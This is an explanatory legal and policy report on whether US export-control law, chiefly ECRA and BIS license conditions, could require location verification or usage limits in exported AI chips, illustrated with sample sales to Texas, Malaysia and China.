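# Legal authority under US export-control and emergency law to require security features in AI chips

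## The chip features at issue and the laws that might require them

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. US companies design most of the chips sold abroad and have them made outside the United States, mainly in Taiwan. Since 2022, the US government has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China and some other countries because the chips could support military and intelligence work. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, administers these restrictions.

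Smugglers have evaded US export controls on AI chips on a large scale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller on its way to the user, and any of them can divert it. Researchers and members of Congress have therefore proposed building security features into the chips themselves, some to show where a chip is and others to restrict what it can do.

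Whether the government can require such features under existing law is unsettled. Officials have wide power over where chips may go, but no statute expressly lets them tell a chipmaker what to build. The power might come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which underlies the present controls, or from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the detailed rules that BIS issues under it. It might also come from the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which lets the President direct industry for the national defense, or the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets the President regulate foreign transactions in a declared emergency.

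### Location verification

Location verification checks where a chip is. Satellite positioning signals are easy to fake and often can't get through the walls of a data center, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains, so most attention has gone to timing a chip's replies to servers at known places.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as a challenge and a response. A server, for example in Singapore, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its private key, a secret value that no other chip holds, and sends the result back. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the matching public key. A valid signature identifies the chip, and the random number rules out a reply recorded earlier. The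 elapsed time limits how far the chip can be from the server.

Suppose the round trip takes 10 milliseconds. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, so the signal traveled at most 2,000 km out and back, and the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, since cables take indirect routes, routers add delay, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. If the server is in Singapore, the chip could be in Kuala Lumpur, roughly 300 km away, but not in Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 km away, because a round trip to Shenzhen through fiber would take at least 26 milliseconds.

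A slow reply narrows down the chip's location much less. At 40 milliseconds, the circle has a radius of 4,000 km and includes both Shanghai and Kuala Lumpur. Using servers in several places helps, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

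An owner who wants to cheat gains little by delaying replies, since a wide circle is itself suspicious. Speeding them up would help more, and O'Gara and colleagues mention private cables and satellite links as ways to do so. Radio signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, which would stretch the 10-millisecond limit from 1,000 km to 1,500 km, still well short of Shenzhen. A more serious attack is to copy the private key into a second device, which could then answer from Malaysia on behalf of a chip in China. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying chips by their physical quirks instead of a stored key, and their prototype re-identified up to 100% of chips in small-scale tests.

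Chips can also be located by methods other than timed replies. CSET's report *Tracking AI Chips* (October 2026) assessed whether five categories of method, including video inspections and inventory software, were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only timed replies and physical inspections passed. In the researchers' simulations of more than 10 million scenarios, physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did, one of the researchers told Tavenner. The choice between the two methods also matters legally, because a power to make exporters admit inspectors does not obviously include a power to dictate what goes into a chip. An agency without the design power may still get much of the information it wants through inspections.

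### Usage limits

A usage limit restricts what a chip can do. One version is offline licensing, in which the chip needs a valid digital license to keep running. O'Gara and colleagues divide the system into a license, a meter and a throttle. The license is a short file, signed by an authorized issuer, that permits a stated amount of work. The meter counts that work, for instance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use about 3.9 quadrillion in 30 days. When the allowance runs out, the throttle slows or stops the chip until the owner loads a new license. The chip checks each license's signature against a public key stored in memory that the owner cannot alter. Each license names one device and carries a serial number, so an owner cannot share it between chips or use it twice. Intel already sells a similar product, Intel On Demand,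 under which customers pay to unlock functions of a processor they own. These digital licenses are separate from export licenses, although a government might want to link the two.

Limits on linking chips make them of little use for training the largest models but leave them useful for smaller jobs. Developers train the largest models on tens of thousands of chips or more that exchange data at high speed, and a limited chip can exchange data quickly with only a few others. In the "fixed set" design, the maker groups chips into a pod, and each chip opens fast connections only to others in the same pod. An adjustable cap is looser, because each chip checks the cryptographic identity of every chip that tries to connect, refuses connections beyond a set number, and accepts a higher number only with a trusted authority's approval. Under either design, an owner who manages to compromise a few chips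 can use them as a bridge between clusters that are supposed to be separate. Methods for training over slow connections are also improving, which makes both designs less effective.

### What firmware can add and what needs new silicon

Firmware is the low-level software stored in a device, and the maker can update it after sale. Such an update may be enough for location verification, because the chips already have the hardware to communicate. James Petrie, a compute security specialist and former Intel firmware engineer, told AI Frontiers that he did not think the update would be much work for Nvidia, the leading US designer of AI chips. Nvidia's conduct since then supports him. Its Fleet Intelligence software, which judges location from server data and communication delays, covers more than 100,000 data-center chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers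 to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It is less certain how well such software holds up against an owner determined to defeat it, because that depends on how well the silicon protects the key.

Usage limits are harder to add afterwards. Many current chips already count the quantities that a meter would track and will not start unless their firmware has a valid signature. But offline licensing also needs tamper-resistant memory for the device's identity and the issuer's public key, and O'Gara and colleagues treat it as an open question whether existing components would withstand attacks by the chip's owner. To limit how many chips can be linked, the software that operators use to manage clusters could report how many work together, but this may be easy to circumvent. A more secure method would encrypt the traffic between chips and ration the keys. Nvidia's H100 has encryption hardware for its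 connection to the host computer, but would probably have needed more to cover the fast links between chips. Securely locking a chip when it enters a forbidden country, without human intervention, may also require deeper changes.

A legal requirement that firmware can satisfy can apply to chips already in warehouses, or even in use. Changes to silicon can take several years to reach production, so a requirement that needs new silicon has to bind the designer long before anyone knows who will buy the chip. A law that regulates individual sales is poorly suited to imposing such a requirement.

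### Statute, regulation and license

A statute is a law that Congress passes. A regulation is a rule that an agency writes under a statute. It binds everyone it covers but is valid only as far as the statute allows. An export license is the agency's permission for a particular applicant to carry out a transaction that the regulations would otherwise prohibit. BIS can attach license conditions to that permission, and a party that breaks them commits a violation.

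A November 2026 rule illustrates all three. Commerce invoked ECRA, the statute, to issue the 132-page rule without first taking public comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), amended the EAR to require a license for exporting advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. A company with a customer in one of those countries must now apply for a license, unless an exclusion covers the sale, and BIS decides on the application.

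Regulations can be made and undone more quickly than statutes. The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS had issued in January 2025 and announced four months later that it would not enforce. A chip-feature requirement based only on regulation could also be repealed, perhaps before the chips are ready.

### Four ways to obtain a feature

The government's most direct option is to order a chipmaker to build a feature such as location verification or a usage limit into its products, wherever it sells them. Because the order would apply even to chips that never leave the country, it would need a statute that covers domestic production.

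Another way is to forbid the export of chips that lack the feature, while still allowing their sale in the United States. The Chip Security Act, a bill now before Congress, takes this approach. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill as introduced would require chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export if they are covered by 3A090 or 4A090, the control-list entries for advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them.

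BIS could also require the feature as a condition of licensing a particular sale. This needs less legal authority, since BIS may refuse the license. It works only for sales that need a license, and the condition binds only the parties to that license.

Finally, the government could offer easier export terms for chips that have the feature. For example, it could make the feature a requirement for a license exception, which is a standing permission to export without an application if the sale meets stated requirements. The November rule already contains a similar arrangement. Its new license requirement for the five countries does not apply to buyers with US headquarters or a US parent, provided that the exporter files reports giving BIS information about the sale. Requiring a chip feature would be a new kind of condition. Sellers could still decline and apply for a license in the ordinary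 way.

A seller can also require a feature without a legal mandate. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require non-US "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It gave no start date. A seller can relax a requirement it sets, which is one reason to ask what the law could require.

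### Three sample sales

A single hypothetical example can show how far each law reaches. A US company designs an accelerator that is made in Taiwan and is powerful enough to fall under 3A090, and sells it to three customers.

The first is a data center in Texas. The chip enters the United States and stays there, so BIS has no export to license and no export terms to ease. The company might still put a feature in this chip to avoid making two versions, but export law would not require it to.

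The second customer is a cloud firm in Malaysia with no US parent, and the chip is shipped to it directly from Taiwan. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Although the chip never enters the United States, US rules apply to it through the foreign-direct product rule, which brings foreign-made goods under the EAR when their makers use specified US technology or tools. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the November rule kept this provision's worldwide scope for advanced chips. The sale has needed a license since November 19, 2026. The controls also cover later reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and in-country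 transfers (changes of user or use within one country).

The third case is a sale to a buyer in China, which needed a license before November and still does. The case is realistic. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) discusses the US decision to allow sales there of the H200, an advanced Nvidia accelerator. The government has the most leverage in this case because it can refuse the sale, but it also has the most reason to doubt that a feature will keep working once a capable owner has the chip.

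For each of these sales, does any current law let the government require location verification or a usage limit, and if so, in which of the four ways and from whom?

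## What the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department require

ECRA gives the Commerce Department strong authority over the sales to Malaysia and China and almost none over the sale in Texas. Commerce can refuse to let an advanced chip go abroad, so it can probably require a security feature as a condition of export. It is much more doubtful that Commerce could order chipmakers to build the feature without tying the order to export permission. Congress never mentioned chip design in the powers it gave Commerce over commercial goods, so any such order would have to rest on a few general phrases.

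Those phrases are in Title 50 of the U.S. Code (*War and National Defense*), and the section numbers below refer to the Code. In section 4812, Congress directed the President to control exports. In section 4813, it gave the Secretary of Commerce sixteen tasks for carrying out the controls, and BIS does most of that work.

### Provisions that might reach a built-in feature

The best candidate for authority to require security features is section 4813(a)(5)(A), which lets the Secretary attach "conditions or restrictions" to licenses and other authorizations. Congress did not limit what these can cover, so BIS could license a shipment to Malaysia on condition that every chip in it responds to location checks. This broad reading is better than a narrower one, under which a condition can govern only what the parties do under the license, such as who uses the chips and what reports they file, and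 not a design the maker settled long before anyone applied. BIS could easily rewrite a design condition as a rule of conduct by allowing the exporter to ship only chips that have the feature. It would also be strange if BIS could refuse a sale outright but could not allow it on terms that address its reason for refusing. Even on the broad reading, however, the provision helps only where a sale needs a license or some other authorization.

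Section 4813(a)(7) could support a broader requirement, because it does not depend on a license. It directs the Secretary to "require measures for compliance" with the export controls. If the rules allow a chip to be in Malaysia but not in China, a location check shows whether its owner has complied, and the word "measures" is broad enough to cover firmware. But companies usually comply through customer screening, record-keeping and staff training, and Congress may have meant only those. Section 4820(d) gives that narrower reading some support, because in it Congress asked the Secretary to publish guidelines that help companies set up export control programs "on a voluntary basis". If Congress left even these programs voluntary, it is less likely to have authorized compulsory changes to products in (a)(7). That inference is not very strong, though, since voluntary programs can exist alongside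 compulsory measures, some of which BIS already imposes. Its November 2026 rule requires data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate who owns their customers.

A compliance measure must also support an existing control, and this requirement matters more for usage limits than for location verification. Location checks support rules about where chips may go, which BIS has had for years. A cap on linking chips needs a rule that already restricts how much linked computing power a buyer may have or share. Without such a rule, the cap would be a new restriction, and BIS would need a different power to impose it.

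Under section 4813(a)(9), the Secretary must require "identification of items" to the extent feasible, to help enforcement. Read narrowly, this means exporters must label their goods, record serial numbers and state the control-list entry on their paperwork. A private key inside the chip also identifies it, and does so more reliably than a serial number on the case, which a smuggler can replace. The phrase "to the extent feasible" suggests that Congress expected the means of identification to depend on the technology. The provision might therefore support a requirement for a well-protected key, which is the hardest part of a location check to add after manufacture, but BIS would need another power to require a usage limit or the timed replies that a location check also depends on.

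The list in section 4813(a) ends with a catch-all, (a)(16), for "any other action as is necessary to carry out" the controls and not otherwise prohibited by law. No law prohibits a feature requirement, and BIS could argue that smuggling on the present scale makes one necessary. But where Congress wanted the Secretary to impose duties on companies, it used the word "require", as in (a)(7) and (a)(9). The catch-all uses "undertake", which more naturally describes things the Secretary does, such as setting up an inspection program. BIS would also have to explain why inspections would not be enough. CSET's cost comparison of inspections and timed replies would help, but showing that a feature requirement is more efficient would not quite show that it is necessary.

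The remaining provisions are weaker. Section 4812(b)(7) directs the President to enforce the controls "through means such as regulations, requirements for compliance, lists of controlled items" and guidance. The words "such as" leave room for other means, which could include a chip feature, but all of the listed examples are legal instruments or documents. Section 4814(b)(2) provides for officials to approve "standards for compliance" and procedures for "end-use monitoring", meaning checks on what happens to goods after a sale. Location verification fits both descriptions, but the section concerns how Commerce shares decisions with the Defense, State and Energy Departments, and it places no duty on companies. Monitoring can also mean visits by officials, which section 4820(a)(7) expressly authorizes as post-shipment verifications. These passages support a broad reading of section 4813(a)(7)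 but are poor sources of power on their own.

BIS may be able to learn where chips are without authority over their design. Section 4813(a)(8) lets the Secretary require US and foreign persons to supply information necessary to carry out the controls. BIS could require exporters to report the location of each exported chip regularly and let them choose how to find it. An exporter with software such as Fleet Intelligence would presumably use it. The reason for wanting a secure feature is that these reports would be only as trustworthy as the method used to locate the chips.

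### Refusing exports of chips that lack the feature

BIS could also write a general rule without relying on the compliance provisions. It maintains the list of controlled items under section 4813(a)(1) and prohibits unauthorized exports under (a)(3). Using these powers, it could announce that it will deny a license for any 3A090 chip that lacks location verification. This would formally be an ordinary export restriction, but a designer would have to change its product to sell it abroad. BIS would have to notify two congressional committees before amending the EAR but would not need their consent.

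BIS already sorts chips by technical properties. In a January rule, BIS (2026) moved some applications to sell chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Designers already build chips to fit such thresholds, and a threshold based on a security feature would work the same way.

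Performance thresholds measure how much a chip could add to a foreign military's abilities, but a location feature affects how easily BIS can find the chip. A chipmaker could therefore argue that Congress authorized controls on dangerous goods, not on goods that are hard to police. BIS could reasonably reply that a chip it cannot trace is more likely to reach a user it is trying to exclude. This route seems sounder than a freestanding order under (a)(7) because it uses a power that BIS plainly has.

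### Transactions, and the activities Congress listed

All these powers serve to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Section 4812(a)(1) covers these transactions whether the person making them is American or foreign. The U.S. Code's definitions of the three terms do not include designing or manufacturing a chip.

Congress let the President control some activities of US persons directly, even when nothing is shipped. Section 4812(a)(2) covers activities relating to nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, whole plants for making chemical-weapon ingredients, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. Congress added the word "security" in 2022, after advanced chips had become a concern, but did not add chip design.

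The word "design" does appear in section 4813(d), which requires US persons to get a license before supporting the design, development or production of nuclear devices, missiles and most of the other weapons-related items on the list. Congress evidently knew how to regulate design explicitly, which is perhaps the best textual argument against reading a power over design into a phrase like "measures for compliance". The argument is much weaker against a design requirement imposed as a license condition, because a company can keep its design and give up the export.

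### How US law reaches a chip shipped from Taiwan

Section 4812(a)(1) covers only items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", and Congress did not define that phrase for foreign-made goods such as the chip in the sample sales. BIS filled the gap with a regulation, the foreign-direct product rule.

The version for advanced chips, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, has a test for the product and a test for its destination. The product must be on a list that includes 3A090 and 4A090. It must also either be made directly from listed technology or software that is subject to the EAR, such as certain design software, or come from a plant whose equipment is itself the product of listed US technology or software. A Taiwanese foundry whose essential machines come from US technology meets the plant condition, even if the finished chip contains no American part.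 Any location in the world now meets the destination test.

A chip that meets both tests is subject to the EAR, but its sale does not necessarily need a license, and BIS's leverage depends on whether it does. Before November 19, 2026, US rules applied to a chip going from Taiwan to an independent Malaysian cloud firm, but BIS was not enforcing a license requirement for the destination, so it had no license to put conditions on. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the exporter would have needed a license all along if the firm had a Chinese parent.

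BIS also imposes duties on the factories. A January 2025 rule, which BIS (2026) summarized in an April notice, requires foundries and packaging companies that want to ship certain advanced logic chips to treat them as 3A090 chips unless they can overcome that presumption in an approved way. A foreign manufacturer therefore already has to satisfy BIS about what a chip is before shipping it. Asking it to confirm that the chip has a security feature would extend that duty, at least for chips bound for another foreign country.

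Earlier foreign-direct product rules were in force when Congress passed ECRA in 2018, and Congress expressly extended the Act to reexports by foreign persons. A chipmaker could still argue that Congress never approved controls that reach this far abroad, but these facts weaken that argument.

### What the Act's purposes allow

ECRA limits the conditions BIS can impose, even on transactions the act clearly covers. Under section 4811(1), the government may use export controls only after "full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only to the extent necessary to restrict goods that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security, or to significantly further US foreign policy or fulfill international obligations. In *AI Export Controls* (2025), Siwen Cremean, a law student at Berkeley, concludes from this language that regulators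 should assess the economic effects before they impose a control on AI. Cremean also finds that courts nearly always uphold export decisions that have a national security rationale, and ECRA exempts BIS from much of the ordinary judicial review. The limit may therefore matter more when officials draft a rule than when a judge reviews it.

The necessity test may help the government justify requiring location verification. If BIS would otherwise refuse to license sales to Malaysia because of smuggling, allowing the sales on condition of location verification is less restrictive. This reasoning fails for countries where BIS sees no particular risk. To require location verification for every chip sold to Canada or Germany, BIS would need some evidence that smugglers use those countries too, or would start to once smuggling through Malaysia became harder.

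Usage limits are harder to defend because they make chips less useful to honest customers. A cloud firm loses no computing power when its chips answer location checks, but if they can't form large clusters, it has bought a worse product and may prefer a foreign one. Section 4811(3) requires officials to keep evaluating how controls affect US competitiveness and to avoid harming US technological leadership. Congress also stated in section 4811(6) that unilateral controls are generally less effective when the same goods are widely available from foreign suppliers. A worldwide usage limit would therefore become harder to justify as foreign accelerators improved.

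Section 4811(11) appears to be stricter still. It lets officials use the Act's authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the ten paragraphs before it. If every rule had to advance every objective, almost no rule would be lawful, because restricting exports often conflicts with keeping US companies competitive. A more workable reading is that BIS must consider all ten objectives when it pursues any of them. Under that reading, a feature requirement could be lawful if BIS had studied its cost and could explain why the security benefit was worth it.

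### Chips that stay in the United States

The sale to the Texas data center is not one of the three covered transactions. The shipment from Taiwan to Texas is not a reexport, because a reexport must end in a foreign country. Delivery to the data center is not an export, and a later resale to another Texas company is not an in-country transfer, because that term also applies only abroad. BIS could not cover these transactions by rewriting the EAR, because the statute defines the terms.

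This leaves a gap in enforcement as well as in coverage. A smuggler can buy chips in Texas from a seller who has no reason to ask for a license and then ship them to China. The shipment is illegal, but if domestic chips lack location verification, BIS has no signal that the chips have left the country.

An export rule alone would partly close this gap for features built into silicon. A separate version of a chip needs its own manufacturing masks and testing, so the designer would probably put the same circuits in every chip. But it could leave them switched off in chips sold in the United States, for example by loading different firmware. A location check that consists only of firmware would be even easier to leave out. An export rule could therefore put the necessary hardware in the data center in Texas without making anyone use it, and under ECRA the data center would be free to disable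 the feature. The owner's main reason to keep it working would be resale, because a chip exported later would have to meet the rule then.

BIS might try to regulate the Texas chip earlier, when the US company has to send its design to the foundry in Taiwan. Sending the design files is an export because ECRA's definition of an "item" includes technology as well as goods. In principle, BIS could let chip designs go to foreign foundries only if the designs include the feature, wherever the finished chips will be sold. At present, however, a license exception for chip manufacturing makes such transfers easier, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule kept it.

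The text may permit this maneuver, but the Act's purposes count heavily against it. BIS would have to show that the condition prevents some harm from sending a design to Taiwan, even though the agency's real aim would be to regulate a product used in Texas. A company could also avoid the condition by having its chips made in the United States.

### Rented chips

A foreign customer can use a chip without owning it, by sending in work and receiving results while the chip stays where it is. BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia. BIS took a similar view of software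 that foreigners use on a US server, as long as they cannot download it and receive no code, software license key or controlled technology.

This position matters more for usage limits than for location verification. A location check will confirm that a rented chip in Malaysia is where it should be, but a usage limit is supposed to govern how the chip is used once it is there. If the rental is not an export, reexport or transfer, BIS has no rental license to attach a limit to. It has to impose the limit earlier, when the chip is shipped, or find a later event that counts as a transfer.

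The November 2026 rule does both. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. The threshold is a combined TPP of more than 12,000,000 at one data center or across linked ones. An Nvidia H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. If a data center starts serving such customers after it has received its chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires a license for that change too. The statutory basis is presumably the definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in an item's end use even if the item does not move.

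The new rule gives BIS a restriction on the use of computing power for buyers outside the embargoed countries, which it previously lacked. A chip feature could help enforce that restriction, so BIS could now describe a usage limit as a compliance measure. A usage limit would fit the rule poorly, however, because the rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters, and a chip cannot identify who is renting it. A cap that kept every cluster below 760 chips would make large violations harder, but it would also apply to a Malaysian university or a European drug company. A customer could still rent several small clusters whose total exceeded the threshold. A meter that reported how much work a data center did would be more useful, if BIS could compare the figures with the data center's customer records.

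BIS might also be able to control a chip's use through the renewable license files that offline licensing relies on. If a US company sent the files to Malaysia, BIS might argue that each one was a software key and that sending it was an export. This argument would extend BIS's published position, and it would help only after a chipmaker had built the feature.

Part of the rental gap remains open. Wiley Rein's lawyers conclude that the November rule narrows the old position without fully reversing it. Smaller rentals do not need a license, nor do rentals for the commercial recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. Morrison Foerster's lawyers call some of BIS's claims about the legality of past rentals "contestable". The rule also depends on an export or foreign transfer, so it does not appear to cover a data center in Texas that rents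 its chips to a Chinese company. BIS could act there under section 4812(a)(2) if the customer were a foreign military, security or intelligence service, but not if it were an ordinary company.

The Remote Access Security Act would address this by adding remote access to the transactions that ECRA covers. The House passed the bill in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. It had apparently not become law by late June, when two House members introduced a separate Cloud Security Act and still described renting from US cloud providers as a way around the controls, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Their bill would let providers report suspected misuse but not require them to. If the Remote Access Security Act became law, BIS could require licenses for covered rentals and attach limits to them, even for chips in Texas. Cloud providers could meet many such limits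 with their own software, though, so the bill would not necessarily change the chips.

### The three sales under ECRA

BIS cannot require either feature as a condition of a sale in Texas. Its only argument under ECRA is a strained one based on the export of the chip's design, and that argument does not apply if the chip is made in the United States.

The Malaysian sale, by contrast, has needed a license since November 19. BIS could very probably make location verification a condition of that license, and it has an obvious reason to, because it singled out Malaysia for its risk of diversion. It could also adopt a general policy of refusing licenses for chips that lack the feature. BIS could make a usage limit a license condition too, but it would have to explain why limiting every use of the chips was necessary to stop diversion or large rentals to Chinese companies. For chips that reached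 an independent Malaysian firm before the rule took effect, BIS has no license to put conditions on. It could ask for information about their location now, but to require a firmware update it would have to wait for another export, reexport or transfer, or rely on the disputed reading of "measures for compliance".

BIS has the strongest case for requiring either feature when the buyer is in China, because it can refuse the sale and because military use is the concern Congress wrote into section 4811. It may be able to show that a usage limit is necessary for China even if it could not show this for Malaysia. In both foreign sales, however, the license applicant may be a server manufacturer with no control over the chip's design. BIS can stop that company from shipping chips without the feature, but the chip's designer has to decide whether the foreign market is worth changing the design for.

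## How a license condition could require a chip feature

BIS's safest legal way to require a chip feature is to attach a condition to an export license. The condition's effect depends on the EAR's licensing rules, which determine who can propose it, who must obey it and how long it lasts. Those rules are in Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and section numbers in the 700s below refer to that title. This section uses the shipment to the Malaysian cloud firm as an example.

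### From application to approval

The exporter applies through SNAP-R, BIS's online system, and identifies the chips, the buyer and the intended use. BIS requires more information for some products. eCFR's *§ 748.6 General instructions for license applications* refers applicants to section 748.8, which lists those products, and to supplement no. 2 to part 748, which describes the extra information. With one amendment to that supplement, BIS could require everyone who applies to export a 3A090 chip to certify that the chip responds to location checks.

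The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews license applications under its *Part 750*. Within nine days of registering an application, BIS must act on it, for example by approving it, announcing that it intends to deny it, or referring it to other departments. The State, Defense and Energy Departments may review any application, and Defense takes a particular interest in items that BIS controls for "regional stability", which include advanced AI chips. A department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. If a department gives no recommendation, BIS assumes it has no objection. Any of these departments could propose location verification as a condition, even if BIS had not considered it.

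If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides. A department that loses can appeal to a second committee, then to a board under the Secretary of Commerce, and finally to the President. The process is limited to 90 days, but the time BIS spends waiting for the applicant to accept proposed conditions doesn't count. Delay therefore hurts the exporter, who has a customer waiting, more than it hurts BIS.

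The condition could also come from a threatened refusal. Under section 750.6, when BIS intends to deny an application, it must give its reasons and identify any changes or restrictions that would lead it to reconsider. In the Malaysian case, it could name diversion as the problem and location verification as the remedy. The applicant has 20 days to respond, and BIS can allow more time for negotiation. That is workable if the chipmaker already has suitable firmware, but new silicon takes years, which is too long to hold one shipment open.

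### Wording the condition and choosing whom it binds

BIS could also write the requirement into the license itself. Under section 750.7(a), a license covers the items, uses and parties described in the application unless a condition narrows it. A location condition for the Malaysian sale might have three parts:

- The exporter may ship only chips that run approved location-checking firmware.
- The cloud firm must leave the firmware on and keep the chips connected.
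- The exporter must promptly tell BIS about any chip that misses its checks or appears to be somewhere else.

These duties fall on different companies. Section 750.7(d) makes the exporter responsible for every condition except those directed at another party. The exporter must tell the cloud firm in writing which conditions apply to it, and the license can require a signed acknowledgment. If the cloud firm then switched the firmware off, BIS could hold the firm directly responsible.

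The chip's designer is harder to bind, because the license applicant may be a server manufacturer. BIS could require the manufacturer to submit a certificate from the designer, but a single certificate may not be enough, because somebody has to keep the list of public keys, run the servers and issue new firmware when attackers find a flaw. The designer is the obvious candidate, so BIS would do better to insist that the designer join the application and accept those duties.

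A condition requiring a cap on linking chips is simpler to write than one requiring offline licensing, because the exporter's duty ends when it ships chips with the cap built in. A condition requiring offline licensing would have to name who issues the digital licenses and specify when the issuer could withhold them.

### After a resale

Suppose that after two years the cloud firm sells half its chips to another Malaysian company. This is an in-country transfer. Since November 2026, such transfers have needed their own license unless the first license already names the buyer as an approved end user. BIS can put the location condition in the new license too.

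If the cloud firm sells the chips without a license, it commits a violation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 764*, which covers enforcement, also prohibits anyone from buying, using, selling or servicing an item while knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it. This could apply to the buyer or a repair company. It does not apply to a buyer who is unaware of the violation, and such a buyer never agreed to keep the firmware running. Location checks would not reveal the sale if the chips stayed in the same area.

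The November rule requires no license for a sale to an American company's data center in Malaysia if the seller files the necessary reports. Under section 750.7(i), license conditions end when the items "can be exported or reexported without a license", unless the same conditions would apply anyway. The buyer could therefore argue that the location condition ended with the sale, or even before it.

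BIS could avoid that argument by writing the duty into the EAR, so that it applies to whoever has the chip. The November rule does something similar for rentals. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule's license requirement applies even to a data center that had no part in the original sale. But BIS would still need to identify a transfer before it could require a passive owner to maintain a feature.

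### Breach, penalties and revocation

Disabling the firmware would breach the license. Section 764.2(a) covers both doing what a license forbids and failing to do what it requires.

Section 764.2(g) treats every statement to BIS, including a certification, as continuing in effect, and the person who made it must report any material change immediately. A designer that had certified its location checks would have to tell BIS if it learned that smugglers could copy the chips' private keys. This duty would suit security features well because they often fail after the chips go on sale, and the designer is likely to be among the first to find out.

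Section 4819 of ECRA caps civil fines at $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. On a shipment worth $30 million, the fine could reach $60 million. BIS can also issue a denial order, which cuts a company off from some or all goods under the EAR. A willful violation is a crime, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

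BIS can revise, suspend or revoke a license without notice under section 750.8, and it can order a shipment returned while it is on its way. It could revise an existing license to add a location condition before the remaining chips leave. But revocation does not bring back chips that have arrived, and a foreign company with no American assets may ignore a fine.

The threat of a denial order means more to a cloud firm that wants to keep buying American chips than to a smuggler's shell company, which it does little to deter. Such a company can be set up in hours or days for as little as a few thousand dollars, according to *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a proposal by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published on rebuilding.tech in the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook.

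Offline licensing would allow revocation to affect chips that were already abroad, provided the owner had not defeated the mechanism. If the export license required the issuer to stop renewing digital licenses after a breach, the chips would slow down or stop when their allowance ran out.

### "Is informed" letters

When an export does not already need a license, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can sometimes require one by notifying the exporter, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. BIS's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* allows this only if there is an unacceptable risk that the goods will serve a military end use, or reach a military end user, connected with one of seven countries, including China and Russia. The Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration gives or directs the notice, which can be oral if a written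 version follows within two working days.

Nvidia received such a notice on August 26, 2022. According to the company's securities filing, quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022), Nvidia immediately needed a license to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips, or systems containing them, to China and Russia. The two chips were then its most advanced for data centers. Lowenstein Sandler's *Global Trade & National Security's Trade Matters Newsletter* (2022) links the letter to section 744.21 and adds that BIS rarely uses such letters.

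This short procedure had large effects. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022) reported that Nvidia might lose $400 million in sales in one quarter and might have trouble finishing the H100. Within days, the government authorized some of the company's work for a limited time. In April 2025, another notice imposed a license requirement on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The company expected a charge of $5.5 billion, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

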